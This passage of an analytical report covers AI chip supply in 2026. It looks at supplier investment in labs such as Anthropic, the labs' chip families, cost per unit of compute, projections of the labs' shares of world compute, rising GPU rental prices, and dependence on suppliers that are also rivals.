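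Nvidia's guarantee also determines which chips OpenAI can use there, because Nvidia will be the site's only supplier of AI computing equipment. OpenAI will have to put any TPUs it buys elsewhere.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several chip companies also own shares in the labs that buy from them. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it separately sold about $26.0 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, according to Anthropic (2026). These shares carry no votes, so they don't give the suppliers a say in which chips Anthropic buys.

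Google and Amazon had already invested earlier in the year, and their agreements tie some of the money to computing contracts. Zinner gives the terms:

| Supplier | Shares bought in spring 2026 | Further financing available | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Up to $20 billion | Revenue targets and terms in other compute contracts |
| Amazon | $5.0 billion | Up to $15 billion | Progress on computing capacity, in steps of $5 billion |

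Google's $20 billion may be smaller now, by up to $10 billion, if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Amazon can hold at most 12% of Anthropic, so it still has $6.2 billion of old loans that it couldn't convert into shares. When the loans come due, Amazon can choose to deduct the repayment from what it owes Anthropic under some of their other agreements.

Forlini adds that Broadcom has offered Anthropic up to $42 billion of financing. Zinner explains that Anthropic can only use the money to rent Broadcom's equipment, so Broadcom would in effect be lending Anthropic the money to pay Broadcom.

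Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's money can come back to it as sales. These deals could fund only a small part of Anthropic's orders. The three credit lines and the November share sale total at most $103 billion, about 11% of the $900.9 billion it has committed to spend. The rest has to come from customers and other investors.

AMD has used its own shares to win orders. It gave OpenAI and Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares each, at one cent per share, as they install its GPUs and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The deals work like a discount that grows with AMD's share price, much like Amazon's arrangement with Astera Labs.

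### The labs by chip family

The table combines the chips each lab uses with those it has ordered or plans to order. "None known" means no public report connects the lab to that chip family.

| Lab | Nvidia GPUs | TPUs | Trainium | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most of its compute; about 12 GW existing and planned | Plans to buy, terms not final | About 2 GW ordered | AMD, Cerebras and its own Jalapeno |
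| Google DeepMind | Some in Google's fleet, use by the lab unclear | Nearly all of its compute | None known | None known |
| Anthropic | In use; up to $120.5 billion more from SpaceX | In use; $161.2 billion of leases, plus part of the Google Cloud contract | In use; probably most of the $110.0 billion Amazon contract | Some AMD |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Most of its compute; millions more ordered by Meta | Meta has agreed to rent some | None known | Up to 6 GW of AMD ordered by Meta; Meta's own MTIA |
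| SpaceXAI | All of its known compute; SpaceX rents part of the fleet to Anthropic and Google | None known | None known | None known |

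## How chip supply affects labs' costs, growth and independence

Google DeepMind probably has the cheapest compute of the five frontier labs, because it runs on its parent company's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have to rent theirs, yet Epoch AI estimates that both grew faster than DeepMind in 2025. Renting also makes them depend on companies that sell competing models.

### Compute per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that computing power costs Google under $1 per H100-equivalent hour. SemiAnalysis's August 2025 rental survey implies a price of $1.30–1.60 for labs that rent Nvidia GPUs. Dividing a yearly budget by the hourly price and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of H100-equivalents it can pay for year-round.

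| Source of compute | Price per H100e-hour | H100e for $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own chips (upper limit) | $1.00 | 1.14 million |
| Rented H100s or GB200s | $1.30 | 0.88 million |
| Rented H200s or GB300s | $1.60 | 0.71 million |

Google gets at least 30–60% more compute for its money. The gap may be much wider, since SemiAnalysis's figures for the TPU v7 imply an internal cost of $0.55 per H100-equivalent hour. At that cost, $10 billion a year would pay for 2.1 million H100 equivalents.

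Anthropic, however, is closer to Google. Its TPUs cost about $0.69 per H100e-hour, so the same $10 billion would pay for 1.65 million H100e, and Google's own lab would get only about 25% more. Most of Google's advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, which an outside lab can also avoid by renting TPUs.

### Why Google isn't ahead on every measure

Cheap compute does not guarantee a lab the most compute or the best models. DeepMind has access to Google's cheap compute, but by Epoch AI's central estimates it had slightly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 (1.6 million versus 1.7 million H100 equivalents), because more than half of Google's running chips did other work. If Google had given DeepMind 60% of its running chips instead of 46%, DeepMind would have had about 2 million H100 equivalents, more than OpenAI.

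Competitors can also make up for a higher price by spending more. A lab that saves a third per unit of compute still gets less compute than a rival with twice its budget. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, about three times the previous year's. The line in Alphabet's accounts that consists mainly of shared AI research came to $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $22 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Alphabet's includes salaries and leaves out most of the cost of serving customers.

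More compute does not guarantee better models. Anthropic had about a quarter less compute than DeepMind at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding. SpaceX also owned its chips, but it rented a whole data centre to Anthropic.

Some observers think Google lost confidence in DeepMind during 2026, according to Epoch AI. If they are right, Google might earn more by renting TPUs to Anthropic than by giving them to its own researchers. Google's managers decide how much DeepMind benefits from the company's cost advantage.

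### How long OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute each lab had a year earlier. The 2025 figure for SpaceXAI comes from Epoch AI's documentation and is slightly higher than the one given above.

| Lab | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 5.7× |
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 4.5× |
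| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.0× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 3.8× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3.1× |

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled over the same year, so most of these labs' shares of it grew. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational compute at the end of 2025. Using the newer figures in the table, that share comes to 18% if chips take one quarter to install and 24% if they take two.

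A lab can't outgrow the industry forever, because its share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their compute then grows a third faster than the total:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The last column below shows how fast everyone else's compute would grow over the following year.

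| Years from the start | The two labs' share | Everyone else's growth in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.8× |
| 1 | 27% | 2.6× |
| 2 | 36% | 2.4× |
| 3 | 47% | 2.1× |
| 4 | 63% | 1.3× |
| 5 | 84% | Impossible |

In the sixth year the two labs would need more compute than exists, but supply would already be tight in the fifth, when all other users together could add only about 30% to their own compute. Those users include Google and Meta, which own many of the chips. For the labs to get the compute they need, these companies would have to prefer renting out their chips to using them.

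Labs would run out of room to grow sooner if more of them grew at this pace. The five frontier labs together had about 38% of operational compute, assuming a delay of one quarter, and at this pace would reach 100% in less than three and a half years.

### What would break the projection

The projection is very sensitive to the gap between the lab's growth rate and the world's, and the evidence for that gap is limited. Epoch AI bases its estimate of OpenAI's growth on OpenAI's power capacity. A second method, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gives 0.51 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. This 3.2× growth is barely faster than the world's, and at that pace a lab would need about nine years to double its share.

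OpenAI's plans also point to slower growth. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips keep improving at the same rate, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year, and its share would take six or seven years to double.

If the world's total compute grew more slowly, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share would rise faster. Epoch AI's figure for growth in the total is 2.6-fold for the year to November 2026. If that rate continued and the two labs still quadrupled their compute every year, their share would go from 20% to 100% in less than four years.

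Once the labs use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds chips. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require more than doubling capital spending every year, even though a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. AI progress could continue without that growth in spending, because the stock of chips keeps growing for years at constant spending, and researchers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

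Lenders could halt growth sooner, but they haven't so far. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit on growth. This is good evidence of lenders' willingness to fund one lab whose revenue was rising fast. However, a supplier guaranteed most of the debt, and suppliers can't guarantee unlimited amounts.

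Demand is harder to predict than lending. According to Kahn, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic's compute commitments for the year to September 2027 are $70.7 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. The money on hand can cover a bad year, but it is only about a sixth of those commitments, and Anthropic's own later total for them is higher.

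### Shortages and rental prices in 2026

Labs have to order much of their compute before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic had bought too little, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier warned that there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much.

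By May, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Prices kept rising over the summer, even for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, recorded a 22% rise in the H100's rental price in one month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips were apparently renting old ones instead.

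| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100 per hour | B200 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Ornn | $2.69 | – |
| Early September | Ornn | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| September | Nebius list price | $3.85 | $7.15 |
| From 1 October | Nebius list price | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Mid-October | Index of actual rentals | $2.74 | – |
| Mid-October | Median advertised price | $3.53 | – |

The figures for Nebius, a cloud company, come from 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, and those for mid-October come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius's price increases of 17% for the H100 and 19% for the B200 are the clearest sign of a shortage, because they compare the same service before and after. The October index may differ from Ornn's because prices had fallen back, or only because it covers different rentals.

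Most of the prices in the table are for renting at short notice, while the August 2025 price of $1.30 an hour for an H100 is for three-year contracts, so the gap between them does not mean that the labs' costs more than doubled. A lab with long contracts pays the higher prices only for compute it adds at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, when short-term compute cost it $5.0 billion.

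Anthropic's priorities also contributed to its shortage. Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier, which implies about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. If all of that was compute, serving fell from 44% of Anthropic's compute spending to 27%, and development accounted for almost four-fifths of the increase in compute spending. Both figures come from the prospectus, so different definitions are less likely to explain the fall than in the earlier comparison with press reports.

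Anthropic was thus limiting customers' use while spending most of its new money on research. It could probably have served more people by delaying some experiments, though not all research chips are suitable for serving. More efficient models may also account for part of the fall. Google seems to have put customers ahead of research, as its researchers were reportedly waiting for TPUs it had promised to customers.

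### Playing suppliers against each other

Anthropic pools compute from all its suppliers and uses its own software to assign each job to a chip based on price, performance and other factors. It says in its prospectus that this reduces its dependence on any one supplier and gives it access to more compute. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026), thinks this flexibility threatens Nvidia's pricing power, because a customer that can move work among four kinds of chip has a much stronger negotiating position.

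During a shortage, a lab that can run its software on several kinds of chip can use whichever is available. In May 2026, Anthropic could use SpaceX's spare Nvidia GPUs while it waited for Trainium from Amazon and TPUs from Google. A lab whose software ran only on TPUs would have had to wait for more TPUs.

Supporting another chip family costs money. Anthropic needed "years of significant investment" to build the software, according to Forlini. If a lab saves as much on TPUs as Anthropic does and spends $200 million a year on engineers to support them, it breaks even at about 100,000 H100e. All five frontier labs have enough work to reach that scale, but a small developer doesn't. In 凤凰网's report, D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria makes the same point about smaller companies.

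Salaries may not be the main cost. Each new chip needs its own tuning, and engineers who divide their time among four kinds of chip may get less out of each. If that lowered the useful output of Anthropic's fleet by 5%, a made-up figure for illustration, it would have wasted about $0.5 billion of compute in the third quarter. That is ten times the $50 million that the engineers in the example would cost in a quarter. Moorhead says that switching is still difficult, especially for training.

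Long contracts weaken a lab's bargaining position further, because it can't credibly threaten to move work it has already promised to pay for. Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 are about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter spending. It can still negotiate over additional orders, but most of its existing commitments would cost the same even if another supplier offered a better price.

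Those contracts protect Anthropic if rents keep rising but hurt it if they fall. The hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin compares GPUs to airlines. Both cost little to run once bought, so if there is too much capacity, owners would rather cut prices steeply than leave it idle. Labs that rent at short notice would then pay less right away, but Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon the minimum payments.

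There is little sign yet that labs using several kinds of chips have forced down Nvidia's prices. Nvidia's gross margin rose in the year to October 2026, and Anthropic, one of these labs, still spends billions of dollars on Nvidia compute. Brad Gastwirth of the research firm Circular Technology argues that a wider choice of chips doesn't remove Nvidia's lead in performance, networking and software. But some concessions may not show up in list prices or margins, such as Nvidia's investments in labs that might otherwise switch.

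Its own chip would give Anthropic another option. In August 2026 it hired Amir Salek, who founded Google's custom-chip business and led work on the first seven generations of TPU, to build a chip design team (鲍, *Anthropic自研芯片落子*). It also placed a first order of about $250 million with Fractile, a British chip start-up. Anthropic is designing an inference chip with partners, and Samsung will reportedly manufacture it (Martindale, 2026, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*). In the same period Anthropic secured about 3.5 GW of TPU capacity for 2027, so it clearly doesn't expect its own chip to replace Google's soon.

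### Suppliers that are also rivals and investors

Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with chips, own stakes in the company, sell competing models and buy access to Claude. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

Google's shares in Anthropic give it a reason to rent out scarce TPUs that it could otherwise keep for DeepMind. At SemiAnalysis's estimated margin of $0.32 per TPU-hour, renting 600,000 TPUs to Anthropic would earn Google about $1.7 billion a year. When Anthropic filed for its share sale in June 2026, investors had most recently valued it at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which named Google and Amazon among the likely biggest winners. At that valuation, even a 1% stake was worth $9.7 billion. If more compute makes Anthropic more valuable, Google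 could gain more from its shares than from the rent.

*Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, by the commentator saanyaojha, adds that cloud companies want a fast-growing lab to depend on them and give them influence over its infrastructure, as well as pay them. Selling TPU capacity to outside customers also lets Google spread the cost of designing TPUs over more chips. If Claude beats Gemini, Google still collects payments from Anthropic for computing and owns shares in the company.

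Refusing to sell TPUs to Anthropic would have slowed a competitor down, at least for a while, because the shortage made it harder than usual to buy chips from Nvidia or Amazon instead. Google sold them anyway, which suggests that its managers valued the revenue and Google's shares in Anthropic more than a lead for DeepMind. They may also have expected Anthropic to find other suppliers before long.

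Amazon has less reason to press Anthropic for better terms because it relies heavily on Anthropic to use its Trainium chips. Each company could seriously harm the other by leaving, so both are more likely to stay.

Anthropic has some protection from its suppliers. Google and Amazon must deliver the capacity they have contracted to provide, and "strategic business partners" hold most of Anthropic's non-voting shares, according to the company. Its plan to lease equipment and data centres directly should also make it less reliant on its rivals' clouds. It will still depend partly on Google, because the first systems it is leasing are TPUs and Google has guaranteed part of the rent on the buildings.

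SpaceX could leave Anthropic short of compute much faster. It competes with Anthropic through its own lab, and either company can end their agreements with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that SpaceX could have all its chips back by the end of May 2027. Once SpaceX is delivering all the agreed compute, Anthropic will pay it about $37 billion a year. Anthropic expects to pay about $46 billion under its longer-term contracts in the year to September 2027. SpaceX would then account for roughly 45% of Anthropic's compute spending, but probably a smaller share of its compute, because the SpaceX chips seem expensive.

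Replacements might not arrive in time. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements as either open to termination or conditional on another company's financing, buildings or approvals. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. SpaceX has a strong reason not to cancel, since it would lose $3.1 billion a month, but it might still cancel if its own lab needed the chips badly enough.

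Regulators examined these relationships before the largest contracts existed. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch cloud companies, limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that others lack. The staff didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. In late 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's partnership with Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. It found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
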